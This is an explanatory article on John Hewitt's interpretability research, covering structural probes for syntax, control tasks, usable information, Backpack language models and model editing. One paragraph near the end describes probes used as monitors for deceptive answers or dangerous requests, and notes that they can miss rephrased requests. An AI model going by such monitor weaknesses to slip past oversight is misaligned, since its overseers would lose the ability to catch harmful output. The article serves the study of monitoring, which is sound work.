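# John Hewitt's view of interpretability, from probing to controllable models

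## Reading sentence structure from a model's vectors

John Hewitt is an assistant professor of computer science at Columbia University and a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. He earned his doctorate at Stanford University under Christopher Manning and Percy Liang. He writes on his home page that he works on the safety, control and efficacy of neural language systems by studying their internal mechanisms.

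Much of this work concerns what would count as understanding a language model. In his dissertation, *Understanding Language Models Through Discovery and by Design* (2024), Hewitt compares two faults. In the 1990s, some of Intel's Pentium processors gave wrong answers to certain divisions. Engineers traced the error to one component, and later processors did not have the error. When Microsoft's Sydney chatbot professed its love to a New York Times journalist, nobody could point to the part that needed fixing. Hewitt says he went back and forth during his doctorate between two ideas of understanding. He began with the first, open-ended exploration of what a model has learned. The second is the ability to repair a model without damaging the rest of it.

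### Words as vectors, sentences as trees

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict either the next word or a hidden one. The model turns each word into a vector, a list of numbers (1,024 of them in the larger models that Hewitt studied in 2019). The vectors pass through a series of processing stages called layers, and each layer revises every word's vector based on the other words. A word's representation is its vector at a given layer in a given sentence.

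Linguists describe sentences quite differently. Take Hewitt's standard example:

> The chef who ran to the store was out of food.

A syntax tree links each word to the word it depends on. In "The chef who ran to the store was out of food", "chef" attaches to "was", because the chef is the one out of food, and "ran" attaches to "chef", because "who ran to the store" describes the chef. Word order could suggest that the store was out of food, since "store" is right beside "was" and "the store was out of food" is a sentence on its own, while "chef" is six words away. In the tree, however, "chef" is one link from "was", and "store" is four links away, through "to", "ran" and "chef".

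Nobody shows the model these trees in training, but they would help it predict words. In a 2019 blog post, *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt imagines two continuations of the story. In one, the chef finds no food and goes on to the next store; in the other, he stocks up and returns to the restaurant. The second is much more likely, but only if the chef, not the store, had run out of food. Hewitt first held that models trained only to predict words come to encode syntax, and in a surprisingly simple form.

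Researchers test this with a probe, a small supervised model they train to predict some property, such as part of speech, from another model's representations. The model under study stays fixed. Hewitt explained in the post that researchers want to know whether the model has learned syntax, but a probe tests a proxy for this, whether the model encodes syntax in a way that this particular probe can extract.

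### How the structural probe works

*A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (Hewitt and Manning, 2019) starts from the fact that trees and vector spaces both have distances. The distances between all pairs of words in a tree determine the tree, since words at distance 1 are neighbours. So if the distances between word vectors matched the distances in the tree, the vectors would contain the tree.

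Raw distances between vectors should not match, because the vectors carry a great deal besides syntax. Hewitt and Manning therefore looked for a linear transformation, a matrix B, that picks out the part of the space where syntax might sit. For two words with representations h_i and h_j, the probe computes a squared distance:

d_B(h_i, h_j)² = (B(h_i − h_j))ᵀ (B(h_i − h_j))

In words: subtract one vector from the other, multiply the difference by B, square each number in the result and add them up. The entries of B are the only thing the probe learns. Training searches for the B that minimizes

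Σ_s (1/|s|²) Σ_{i,j} | d_T(w_i, w_j) − d_B(h_i, h_j)² |

where d_T is the number of links between two words in the true tree, and |s| is the number of words in sentence s. Suppose a candidate B puts "store" and "was" at a squared distance of 2.5. The true figure is 4, so this pair adds 1.5 to the error. The sentence has 11 words and hence 121 ordered pairs, and dividing by 121 keeps long sentences from dominating. The same B has to serve every pair in every sentence, which makes the hypothesis a strict one.

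Hewitt and Manning used the squared distance because they found that it worked better. Hewitt credits Reif and colleagues (2019) with an explanation. Suppose a word has three dependents, each one link from it and two links from one another. With ordinary distances, two dependents can be 2 apart only if they lie on opposite sides of the central word, so a third cannot be 2 from both. With squared distances, each dependent can have its own perpendicular direction, and by Pythagoras the squared distance between each pair is 1 + 1 = 2. Hewitt notes that another measure, the sum of absolute differences, can also reproduce trees exactly, and that why it does worse remains an open question.

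The researchers turn the distances into a parse by computing a minimum spanning tree, the set of links that joins all the words with the smallest total length. *Derivational Probing* (Someya, Yoshida and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure, Prim's algorithm, which starts from one word and repeatedly adds the shortest link that connects a new word to the tree. For the chef sentence this produces ten links, and the score is the percentage of them that also appear in the linguists' tree.

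These links have no direction, so a second probe estimates each word's depth, the number of links between it and the root of the tree. The probe learns a matrix B so that the squared length of the word's transformed vector, ‖Bh_i‖², matches this depth. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent.

### The results of 2019

Hewitt and Manning tested ELMo and BERT, two widely used English models of the time. They took the trees from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of parsed sentences, and computed the scores on sentences held out of training. They had developed their hypotheses on ELMo and then applied them unchanged to BERT, although the two models have different architectures.

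The comparison depends on four baselines. One doesn't use the model and links every word to the next. Another uses ELMo's initial word vectors, which contain no information about context or position. A third averages those vectors over the sentence, giving nearby words more weight. The fourth, which is the hardest to beat, passes the initial vectors through a contextual layer of the same size as ELMo's, with untrained, random weights.

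| Source of the tree | Links correct (%) | Correlation with true distances | Root word found (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 |
| ELMo word vectors, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 |
| Weighted averages of those vectors | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 |
| Random contextual layer | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 |
| BERT-base, layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 |
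| BERT-large, layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 |
| BERT-large, layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 |

An 82.5% score is less impressive given that linking each word to its neighbour in a chain already scores 48.9%, since English words mostly attach to words close by. The 17.2-point gap between ELMo and the random layer is more informative because it comes from ELMo's training. BERT-large leads the same random baseline by 22.7 points.

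The researchers also limited the number of dimensions that B could keep. Accuracy stopped improving beyond 64 or 128 dimensions, out of 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in the other two models. This suggests that syntax takes up a small part of the space, and that this part is about the same size in all three models.

Hewitt and Manning conceded to their reviewers that a deep network trained as a parser would almost certainly score higher. They were looking for something narrower, a global property of the vector space that covers every pair of words and that a single matrix can reveal.

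### Later models and harder sentences

The basic result has held up on later models. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, fitted structural probes to five models and recovered 81.5% of links from BERT-base, 78.8% from DeBERTa-v3, 78.3% from GPT-J-6B, 77.6% from GPT-2 and 76.2% from ModernBERT. Size brought no advantage here, since GPT-J is far larger than BERT-base. For a model whose developers had trained it on sentences with the words shuffled, the figure was 9.3%. So the probe cannot build trees out of mere knowledge of which words tend to occur together. (Shuffling also destroys information about which words are adjacent, and adjacency alone is worth a lot, so the drop is not a pure measure of syntax.)

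When Vigneaux and colleagues scored 42 grammatical relations separately, however, they found large differences behind the average. Set phrases and passive auxiliaries scored near the top, and links between a main clause and an adverbial clause scored near the bottom. Accuracy fell as the two words stood further apart and as the words in the governing position became more varied. Together with the spread of the distances, these factors accounted for about 74% of the variation between relations in BERT-base. A fully abstract encoding of "subject of" or "object of" should depend little on which words fill the slots, and Vigneaux and colleagues read the result as a measure of how far the models fall short of one.

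Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, found the same bias towards neighbouring words in probes of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They built 80,000 artificial sentences to isolate it. When adverbs separated subject and verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", the probes scored about 40 percentage points lower at a distance of only three words. In sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are big", the probes tended to link the verb to "cabinet" as well as to "keys".

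That is a problem for the chef example, which depends on keeping "store" away from "was". In his 2019 post, Hewitt showed four sentences in which BERT-large kept subject and verb close despite intervening nouns, and he left a proper study to others. Diego-Simón and colleagues' results are less favorable, though they report that the error is milder in BERT, which reads in both directions. They also list causes unrelated to the models' grasp of syntax, such as training data in which most linked words are adjacent. Overall, their probes still did far better than simple baselines.

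The largest model in any of this work has about 8 billion parameters. How the frontier systems of 2026 would score is unknown.

### Syntax or word meaning?

A probe that links "chef" to "food" might be following grammar, or it might have picked up that chefs and food go together. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested probes for this problem using nonsense words like those in Lewis Carroll's "Jabberwocky". They took parsed English sentences and replaced many of the words with invented ones that had the right grammatical endings but no meaning. The parse trees stayed the same, so a probe that extracts only syntax should do as well as before.

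It did not, for any of the three models they tried. On the structural probe, which they scored by correlation with the true distances, BERT's lead over a baseline that guesses the most common tree for a sentence of that length fell from 0.078 to 0.037, a loss of 53%. RoBERTa's lead shrank by 77%, and GPT-2 scored 0.580, below even the 0.584 from linking each word to the next. With a second probe, trained directly to predict the correct tree, the models lost 15.4 points of link accuracy on average, but BERT stayed 20.4 points ahead of the best comparison.

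Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's test with invented words shows that the probes rely partly on meaning, and that a high score on ordinary text overstates how much pure syntax they have found. As Hall Maudslay and Cotterell acknowledge, it does not show that the models lack syntax. They trained the probes on real words and tested them on invented ones. A fair test of the models would need nonsense sentences in training too, and they did not have enough invented words for that. Later evidence is mixed. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that a word's predictability in context hardly affects the probe, which suggests some independence from meaning. But even the unexpected words were real words, and the finding of Vigneaux and colleagues on varied governing words suggests that the probe does depend on meaning.

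### Does the model use the tree?

Even if the vectors do encode the syntax tree, the model might not use it. The review *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) states that probing alone gives an upper bound on the relevant information that a model could use.

Testing whether a model uses the structure a probe finds requires changing the model's vectors. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) worked with ambiguous sentences such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if "the dog" starts a new clause. They adjusted BERT's vectors in small steps until the probe's output matched one tree or the other, then ran the remaining layers on the altered vectors. BERT's prediction shifted toward the verb that fit the new tree. This is good evidence that this model, on this task,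 uses something like the structure the probe finds. The same method had no such effect on a version of BERT further trained to answer questions.

Manning later co-authored a paper with a less encouraging result, *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025). It tested whether models with better probe scores also have better grammar. The test gave 32 open models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and checked whether each model assigned the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Structural-probe scores explained about 5% of the differences in grammar performance between models, which was not statistically significant. On three of four especially hard sets, the paper also checked whether the probe had found the relevant link, such as the one between subject and verb. For most models, whether the probe found the link matched whether the model chose the right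 sentence only 40 to 60% of the time, roughly a coin toss.

The two findings are compatible. Agarwal and colleagues made no interventions, and a model can use its encoding of trees even if probe scores are useless for ranking models. Their result rules out inferring good grammar from a high probe score. In 2026, Vigneaux and colleagues still listed it as unproven that models use the encoding at all.

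### The doubt about a learned mapping

Hewitt's more basic worry about his method is that the matrix B is itself learned from real syntax trees. In his dissertation, he says this should cause some scientific discomfort and asks, "how do we know we can't just find, well, anything?"

The baselines give part of the answer. With the same trees and training, the probe recovered only 26.8% of links from word vectors without context, so B cannot produce a parse from just any input. But B is about as simple as a probe can be, and by 2019 many researchers were using small neural networks, which can learn a good deal on their own. Hewitt later tested such probes with control tasks, whose answers are random, so a probe can learn them only by memorizing.

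## What a probe's accuracy can and cannot show

Hewitt's doubts about probing began with his own structural probe paper. In his dissertation, he recalls asking, after finishing it, whether it was interesting merely that some mapping from BERT's vectors to syntax trees existed. Any mapping that works is good enough for building a parser, but finding out what BERT has learned also requires knowing how much of the syntactic information came from the mapping rather than the vectors. Hewitt wanted clear evidence that the neural-network probes then in common use could mislead.

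Hewitt's 2019 blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* uses a camera to explain the problem. One can train a neural network to name the objects in a camera's photographs, but nobody would say that the camera had learned to recognize objects. Word vectors may be like the photographs. If they preserve the whole sentence, a powerful enough probe can find anything in them that it could find in the sentence itself. *Probing artificial neural networks* (Ivanova, Hewitt and Zaslavsky, 2021) borrows neuroscientists' name for this problem, "decoding from the retina". A decoder might identify an object from signals in the eye, but that wouldn't mean that the retina recognizes objects.

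Hewitt came to distrust complex probes and raw accuracy scores, but he still trusted simple probes and spent the next few years working out why simplicity should matter.

### A task that only the probe can learn

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, set out to measure how much a probe can learn on its own. Their main example is part-of-speech tagging, which means labelling each word as a singular noun, a past-tense verb and so on. The Penn Treebank has 45 such tags. To build the control task, a researcher does the following:

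1. List every distinct word in the corpus.
2. Draw one of the 45 tags at random for each word, with common tags coming up more often, as they do in real text. Suppose "chef" draws "past-tense verb".
3. Give every occurrence of the word that same tag, whatever the sentence. "Chef" is now a past-tense verb everywhere.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the random tags, and score it on new sentences.

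No language model can have encoded these tags, because they were drawn at random, independently of its training. A probe can still score well if it identifies the word behind each vector and memorizes that word's tag. Most words in the new sentences also occur in the probe's training sentences, so the memorized tags still apply, but on the remaining words the probe can do no better than chance.

Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as a probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. A probe with high accuracy but low selectivity might have memorized the real tags, since it can also memorize random ones.

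They compared two kinds of probe on the first layer of ELMo. A linear probe multiplies the vector by one matrix to get a score for each tag. A multi-layer probe adds one or two hidden layers, usually with hundreds of units each, so it can combine features of the vector in more complicated ways.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
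| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, with dropout | 97.1 | 67.3 | 29.8 |
| One hidden layer, with dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
| Two hidden layers, with dropout | 97.4 | 94.1 | 3.4 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

Adding one hidden layer to the linear probe raises accuracy by 0.1 points but lowers selectivity by 21.5 points. Shrinking that layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowers accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so the larger probe had far more capacity than the task needed. Even the linear probe gets 71.2% of the random tags right.

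Dropout, which switches off a random part of the network's inputs and units at each training step, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time. It raised the selectivity of the linear probe but did not reliably help multi-layer ones. This is likely because dropout is meant to reduce the gap between accuracy on training data and on new data, and a probe that memorizes each word's label has little such gap when the same words appear in both.

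Hewitt and Liang accepted that a researcher might still want a multi-layer probe. In their second task, the probe had to find each word's parent in the syntax tree. The control version randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one rule, which attached it to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last, and the word kept that rule wherever it occurred. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% of the real parents right and 93.0% of the random ones. But even after Hewitt and Liang had tuned the probes for selectivity, the best multi-layer probe beat the simple one on real syntax by 92.8% to 91.0%. They took this to mean that simple probes miss some syntactic information.

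### Which layer is better?

Several studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second, and had concluded that the first layer represents parts of speech better. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe was also more accurate on the first layer, by 0.6 points (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity there was 5.4 points lower (26.0 against 31.4).

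Word identity could explain this. The first layer is closer to the input, so a probe can more easily identify each word from its vectors. Knowing the word helps a great deal with tagging, because most words have one usual part of speech. But the control task shows only that the probe could recover word identities more easily from the first layer, not that it relied on them to predict the real tags. The post on *Designing and Interpreting Probes* says the result "merely reopens the question".

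The choice of probe can reverse a comparison. With a linear probe, ELMo's second layer scores 96.6% and an untrained layer with random weights scores 96.3%. With a multi-layer probe, ELMo's layer scores 97.0% and the untrained layer 97.1%, so one might conclude that ELMo's training had added nothing. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) mentions a few studies in which more complex probes raised the scores but barely changed the relative trends. The ELMo reversal is an exception to that pattern and involves only tenths of a point, but many claims about layers rest on differences of that size.

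In 2016, Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio compared probes to thermometers that take a network's temperature in many places at once. Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare probes to craftspeople, whose results depend on their own abilities as well as the materials they receive.

### The case for the best probe available

In November 2019, according to his home page, Hewitt gave a talk at Berkeley titled "Probing Neural NLP: Ideas and Problems". The most serious challenge to his approach came the following spring, when Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues argued in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) that researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex.

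Their argument starts from a definition. If probing asks how much information a representation R holds about a property T, the natural measure is mutual information, the amount by which knowing R reduces uncertainty about T:

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the property beforehand, in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the representation is known. Nobody can compute H(T | R) directly. A probe's average error gives an estimate that can be too high but never too low, so a weak probe understates how much information the representation contains about the property. A better probe always gives a closer estimate. On this view, there is no difference between the representation encoding the property and the probe learning the task.

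They then went further and argued that BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. BERT almost certainly gives a different vector to every word in every context, so in principle one could reconstruct the sentence from its vectors. Processing the sentence can't add information about its syntax, and none is lost if the sentence can be recovered. Researchers would therefore learn only about the language from a perfect probe.

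Pimentel and colleagues also objected to the control tasks themselves. Real words are ambiguous ("love" can be a noun or a verb), but in a control task each word has a single tag, so the ideal solution is a lookup table. Selectivity therefore penalizes probes that memorize well. Pimentel and colleagues questioned this penalty, since learning a language involves memorizing many words.

The mathematics is sound, but Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show how far practice can be from the theory. They trained powerful probes on a multilingual BERT in eleven languages and compared it with fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector. BERT's estimated advantage on part of speech was positive in only five languages, and in Turkish it was −4.2%. A negative advantage should be impossible, because in theory the word, and therefore its fixed vector, can be recovered from BERT's vector. Pimentel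 and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of learning that mapping from limited data. They acknowledged that BERT might make syntax easier to extract and urged the field to define "ease of extraction" rigorously, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

The two sides soon came closer to agreeing. In *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) showed that Hewitt and Liang's distinction between a rich representation and a probe that learns the task is valid in information theory after all. They also found that control tasks and the rival method of Pimentel and colleagues have the same errors, apart from irrelevant terms, and mostly lead to the same choice of probe. By October 2020, Pimentel had co-written *Pareto Probing*, which weighs a probe's accuracy against its complexity.

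### Usable information

Hewitt responded by defining ease of extraction. He presented the definition in a September 2020 talk, *Language Probes as V-information Estimators*, and published it in *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021). The paper gives the example of an encrypted document. It has as much mutual information with the document's topic as the readable version does, because mutual information puts no limit on the work of decoding. Anyone who wants to know the topic will still prefer the readable version. Hewitt and colleagues accept that BERT adds no information to the sentence, and conclude that mutual information is the wrong thing for a probe to measure.

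They replace it with usable information, or V-information, which Xu and colleagues had introduced in 2020. The researcher first chooses a set V of permitted predictors, such as all linear probes. The uncertainty about a property Y that remains after seeing R is then the average error of the best predictor in that set:

H_V(Y | R) = inf_{f ∈ V} E[−log f[R](Y)]

Usable information is the reduction in this uncertainty, H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R). If V contains every possible function, it equals ordinary mutual information, and Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion follows. If V is limited, processing can create usable information, as decryption does for a human reader.

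Hewitt's blog post *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* bears on his worry that a probe learns its mapping from labelled data. He imagines boxes that receive very hard logic puzzles, in which each of many variables must be set to true or false. One box prints "blep" or "fren" for each variable. One word means true and the other false, and the printed values solve the puzzle whenever it has a solution. The user must work out from examples which word means which, but that is trivial compared with solving the puzzle. Another box prints a unique number for each puzzle. The number determines the solution, but working out the solution from the number is as hard as solving the puzzle. Both boxes need a decoder, but only the first box's decoder can be simple. Hewitt thinks neural networks are often like the first box.

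### Measuring what a baseline leaves out

Researchers usually compare a representation with a baseline, such as the fixed word vectors at a model's input, by subtracting the baseline's score from the representation's. This understates what the representation adds when the two contain different information about the label. Suppose a label records two coin flips, and the baseline encodes only the first flip while the representation encodes only the second. The label has 2 bits of uncertainty, and each source removes 1 bit. Subtraction gives 1 − 1 = 0 bits, even though the representation supplies the bit that the baseline lacks.

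Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes. One receives the baseline B together with the representation R, and the other receives B with zeros in place of R. The difference between them estimates

I_V(R → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, R)

For the coins, 1 bit of uncertainty remains after seeing the baseline and none after seeing both, so the answer is 1 − 0 = 1 bit. Something similar can happen in language, where a word like "record" can be a noun or a verb. Hewitt describes an imaginary representation that encodes a word's part of speech only where it differs from the usual one. In his example, the baseline gets 75% of the words right and the representation gets 25%, a difference of −50 points. Used together, they get every word right, which is 25 points more than the baseline alone.

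Hewitt and colleagues applied the method with linear probes and returned to ELMo's two layers. For part of speech, subtraction gives 0.20 bits for the first layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditioning on the input vectors gives 0.22 and 0.20. So the first layer does make more information available, but about half of its apparent lead came from information the input already supplied.

The effect is clearer in RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with twelve layers. Measured by subtraction, usable information about part of speech peaks at 0.219 bits in layer 4 and falls to 0.175 in layer 12, a loss of a fifth. Measured with conditioning, it peaks at 0.227 bits in layer 8 and is still 0.219 in layer 12, a loss of about 4%. The upper layers mostly lose information that one could have guessed from the word alone. Conditioning made no real difference to the pattern for names or sentence sentiment.

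All these figures depend on the choice of linear probes, and another set of probes might rank the layers differently. Hewitt and colleagues deliberately do not say which set V is correct. The old dispute about simple and complex probes is therefore unresolved, and researchers have to state their choice of V openly, as a hypothesis about how the model stores the property.

### Knowledge as in a library

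In the post on conditional probing, Hewitt sums up his position as "a system knows exactly what it makes easier to predict". One objection he considers is that a model would come to know more whenever someone invented a better probe. He is willing to accept this, but he also offers another reply, which is that the better probe was always possible, so any experiment gives only a lower bound on what the model knows.

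The other objection is that a model may never use what a probe finds. Ivanova and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers inserted a property at random into half of the inputs and probes then decoded it, which suggests that a property can be decodable without mattering to the task. Hewitt replies that people adapt models like BERT to many new tasks, so a property that is irrelevant to one task may be useful for another. This is a good reason to probe a model that others will build on, but a weaker reason to probe a finished chatbot. Hewitt agrees that causal explanations are particularly important to anyone who relies on a model's own predictions.

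In his 2024 dissertation, Hewitt calls the control task "a bit of a kludge" and says that he and his colleagues worked out the right method only with conditional probing. He still considers simple probes the "saving grace" of the approach, because the problem affects them much less than complex ones.

Hewitt also thinks that a neural network has knowledge in the way a library does. A person who knows something can try to convince you of it, but with a library you have to decide how hard you are willing to read. He calls making a property available to weaker readers "a deep notion of having learned about that property". He allows that others may disagree. The comparison makes knowledge a matter of degree, relative to a reader, and doesn't require the network to have beliefs or intentions.

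### Choosing a probe for its purpose

Ivanova and colleagues argue that the right probe depends on the researcher's goal. If the goal is to find out how a model organizes a property, as with the structural probe, a simpler mapping is a more interesting discovery. If the goal is to find out what the model's next layer could use, the linear probe that many researchers choose may not reflect what that layer can extract, because most layers are nonlinear. If the goal is only to predict the property, the researcher has no reason to limit the probe.

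Researchers in 2025 and 2026 still use probes for the first of these purposes, as the studies of syntax by Diego-Simón, Agarwal, Vigneaux and their colleagues show. Developers now also use probes as monitors. They train a small classifier on a model's internal vectors to flag, for example, deceptive answers or dangerous requests, and run it while the model is in use. Because the aim is prediction, it matters less whether the model had encoded the property or the probe computed it, just as a camera with a recognition network attached can work well as an alarm. Memorization is still a practical danger, because a monitor that has learned to react to particular words may miss the same request phrased differently.

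## Designing models that can be adjusted

Researchers who probe a model study it without changing it, but the second half of Hewitt's dissertation is about building models that people can repair. Intel could correct the Pentium's faulty component without slowing the processor or breaking anything else, but Microsoft could only have repeated Sydney's safety training. That would have changed many or all of the model's parameters, the numbers it learns in training, and might have altered unrelated behaviour without fixing the fault.

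### Exploration and repair

Hewitt calls his first notion of understanding "blue sky exploration". He concedes that engineers can reasonably ask what it is for, since progress in machine learning has rarely come from interpretability. He defends it by imagining an oracle that convinces you that P ≠ NP without explaining why. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but hard to find. Most computer scientists already believe it, so they would learn very little from the oracle. A proof would make the conjecture no more certain, but the ideas in it might help with many other problems. Exploration produces ideas like these, and nobody can tell in advance which will be useful.

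Hewitt's other notion, the ability to repair, is easier to test. He accepts that, by this standard, insight into a model is weak if it gives us no advantage over opaque ways of improving the model.

He considers both notions necessary. Researchers have to explore because they don't yet know the right way to describe how networks store knowledge, and engineers have to design for repair because people already rely on these systems. He made this case in talks at five American universities in early 2024. He had also co-led the interpretability section of a 2021 report by more than a hundred authors on foundation models.

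While working on repairing models, Hewitt began to think about what he calls interpretability-as-control, the idea that we can judge how well we understand a model by whether we can change what we want in it without changing anything else.

### How a Backpack works

Nearly all current language models are Transformers. Each layer of a Transformer mixes information from many words, so almost any change to its internals has effects that depend on the sentence. *Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "The CEO believes that ___". A model may prefer "he", and replacing "CEO" with "nurse" reverses the preference, so the bias seems to come from the profession word. A good fix for the bias should therefore work in every sentence that contains the word.

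They designed the Backpack to make such repairs possible. It predicts the next word as follows:

1. Each word in the vocabulary has several sense vectors (16 in most of the experiments). These are the same in every sentence.
2. A Transformer reads the text so far and computes a weight, never negative, for each sense vector of each word in it.
3. The model multiplies each sense vector by its weight and adds up the results.
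4. It compares the sum with a vector for each word in the vocabulary. This gives every possible next word a score, and the model converts the scores into probabilities.

In symbols, the sum at position i is

o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij C(x_j)_ℓ

where C(x_j)_ℓ is sense vector ℓ of the j-th word and α_ℓij is its weight. If E_w is the vector for a possible next word w, then its score is

E_w · o_i = Σ_j Σ_ℓ α_ℓij (E_w · C(x_j)_ℓ)

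The part in brackets doesn't depend on the sentence. Context changes how much a sense vector counts, through α, but never which words it favours. Because α cannot be negative, a sense vector that favours "she" cannot count against it in any context. Hewitt compares sense vectors to knobs for this reason. The joke in the name "Backpack" is that a backpack is a more orderly bag than the "bag of words", an older method that adds up word vectors without regard to order.

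The Backpack learns its sense vectors from text alone, without designers specifying what each one should mean. In his dissertation, Hewitt argues that designers who fix the concepts in advance will probably make the model worse, and may not even get the control they wanted, since the model could use a concept in a way they did not predict. For the word "science", one sense vector makes "fiction" and "denial" more likely, another "replication" and "citation", and another "settled". The vectors capture different ways in which the word helps to predict what comes next, rather than its dictionary meanings.

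### Turning down a bias

Hewitt and colleagues noticed that the tenth sense vector often carried gender stereotypes about professions. For "nurse", it raises the score of "She" and lowers the scores of "he", "his" and "himself". For "developer", it lowers the scores of "She", "her" and "herself".

The tenth sense of "nurse" scores "he" at −11.39. Suppose the Transformer gives this sense a weight of 0.1 in some sentence. The sense then lowers the score of "he" by 1.139, which makes "he" about a third as likely (e^−1.139 ≈ 0.32) relative to a word that the sense doesn't affect. Halving the sense vector changes this factor to 0.57, and deleting the vector changes it to 1. The same edit applies in every sentence with "nurse", and its effect on the score is proportional to the sense's weight in that sentence.

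To test this, Hewitt and colleagues put 40 profession words into sentences such as "My CEO said that". For each sentence, they divided the larger of the probabilities of "he" and "she" by the smaller, then averaged the results, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack initially scored 4.34. Deleting the tenth sense of each profession word lowered the score to 2.88, and choosing the best amount to remove for each profession lowered it to 2.16, 65% of the way from 4.34 to 1. A comparable Transformer initially scored 7.02, and removing an estimated gender direction from its word vectors lowered its score only to 6.72. The researchers had no good explanation for the Backpack's lower initial score, and they describe the test as a limited setting, with one profession per sentence and no other clue to the person's gender.

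They also changed the topic of generated text by increasing the weight of sense vectors related to words such as "sports" or "music". A separate classifier judged whether each text was on topic, and a measure called MAUVE scored how closely the generated text as a whole resembled human writing (higher is better). At the strongest setting, 35.3% of the Backpack's texts were on topic, with a MAUVE score of 0.83. PPLM, an established method for Transformers, reached 37.7%, but its MAUVE score was 0.41. The control could still fail badly. At a middle setting, the paper's first on-topic fashion text from the Backpack soon becomes the word "fashion" repeated over and over.

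### What the knobs cost

Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of 40, 100 and 170 million parameters. Each Backpack contains a Transformer, and they compared it with a standalone Transformer of that size. Most of the Backpack's additional parameters were in its sense vectors. The largest Backpack had a perplexity of 20.1 on held-out web text, against 20.2 for the 124-million-parameter Transformer. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, so lower is better.) The Backpack was more accurate at predicting words that depend on distant context (37.5% against 34.9%), but less accurate on a test of English grammar (76.3% against 81.9%). It also took about 38% longer to process text.

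The Backpack's adjustable design caused almost no loss in prediction quality, but it made the model larger and slower. The smallest Backpack's perplexity was 2.9 points better than that of its comparison Transformer, but at the largest size the difference was only 0.1. Hewitt and colleagues could not train a larger Backpack, and they list scale as a fundamental uncertainty.

They also didn't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as Transformers. They had often heard that adding up fixed vectors could not handle negation, for example, and they reply that the network computing the weights can recognize a "not" and shift weight to other senses, if words earlier in the text have suitable ones. Another limit is that models split rare words into fragments, and the sense vectors of a fragment that belongs to no particular word are hard to interpret. They tested only English, though Hao Sun and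 Hewitt later built a Chinese version with sense vectors for individual characters.

"Backpack Language Models" states that no architecture is inherently interpretable, including the Backpack. The architecture guarantees how a sense vector acts on the output, but not that the vector will mean anything useful to a person. Listing the words a sense favours most gives only a partial view, since the sense assigns a score to every word in the vocabulary.

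### Measuring a repair

The gender test measured whether a repair worked, but it measured little of what else the repair changed. Hewitt explains why this matters with a joke from the webcomic xkcd, which points out that a drug that kills cancer cells in a dish may not be much of an achievement, because a handgun does that too.

*Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (Hewitt, Chen and colleagues, 2024) sets rules for testing both. For each behaviour, a method gets one simple example, such as "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis". The researchers then test the edited model on harder text, such as a descriptive paragraph that leads up to the capital. The model succeeds if it gives the right answer a probability of at least 20%, a low threshold chosen because many other continuations are reasonable. Six sets of examples cover capitals, chief executives, recent changes in the world, stereotypes,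 gendered pronouns and the grammar of rare verbs.

Each method must also stay under a cap on the model's loss, its average error in predicting general text:

new loss / original loss ≤ 1 + ε

The researchers capped the increase in average loss at 0.1%, 0.01% and 0.001%. Under the strictest cap, a model with a loss of 3 could have its loss rise by at most 0.00003. The average can stay within the cap even if the edit damages closely related predictions, so separate tests check, for instance, that a model that has just learned the capital of Japan can still name Kyoto when the text describes Kyoto.

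Hewitt and his coauthors developed sense finetuning for the Backpack. The method finds the sense vectors that get more weight in the training example than in ordinary text, usually about ten out of some 800,000, and trains only those. To teach the model that the capital of Nauru is Yaren, the method adjusts senses of "aur", a fragment of "Nauru", so that the fragments of "Yaren" become more likely whenever the model gives weight to those senses.

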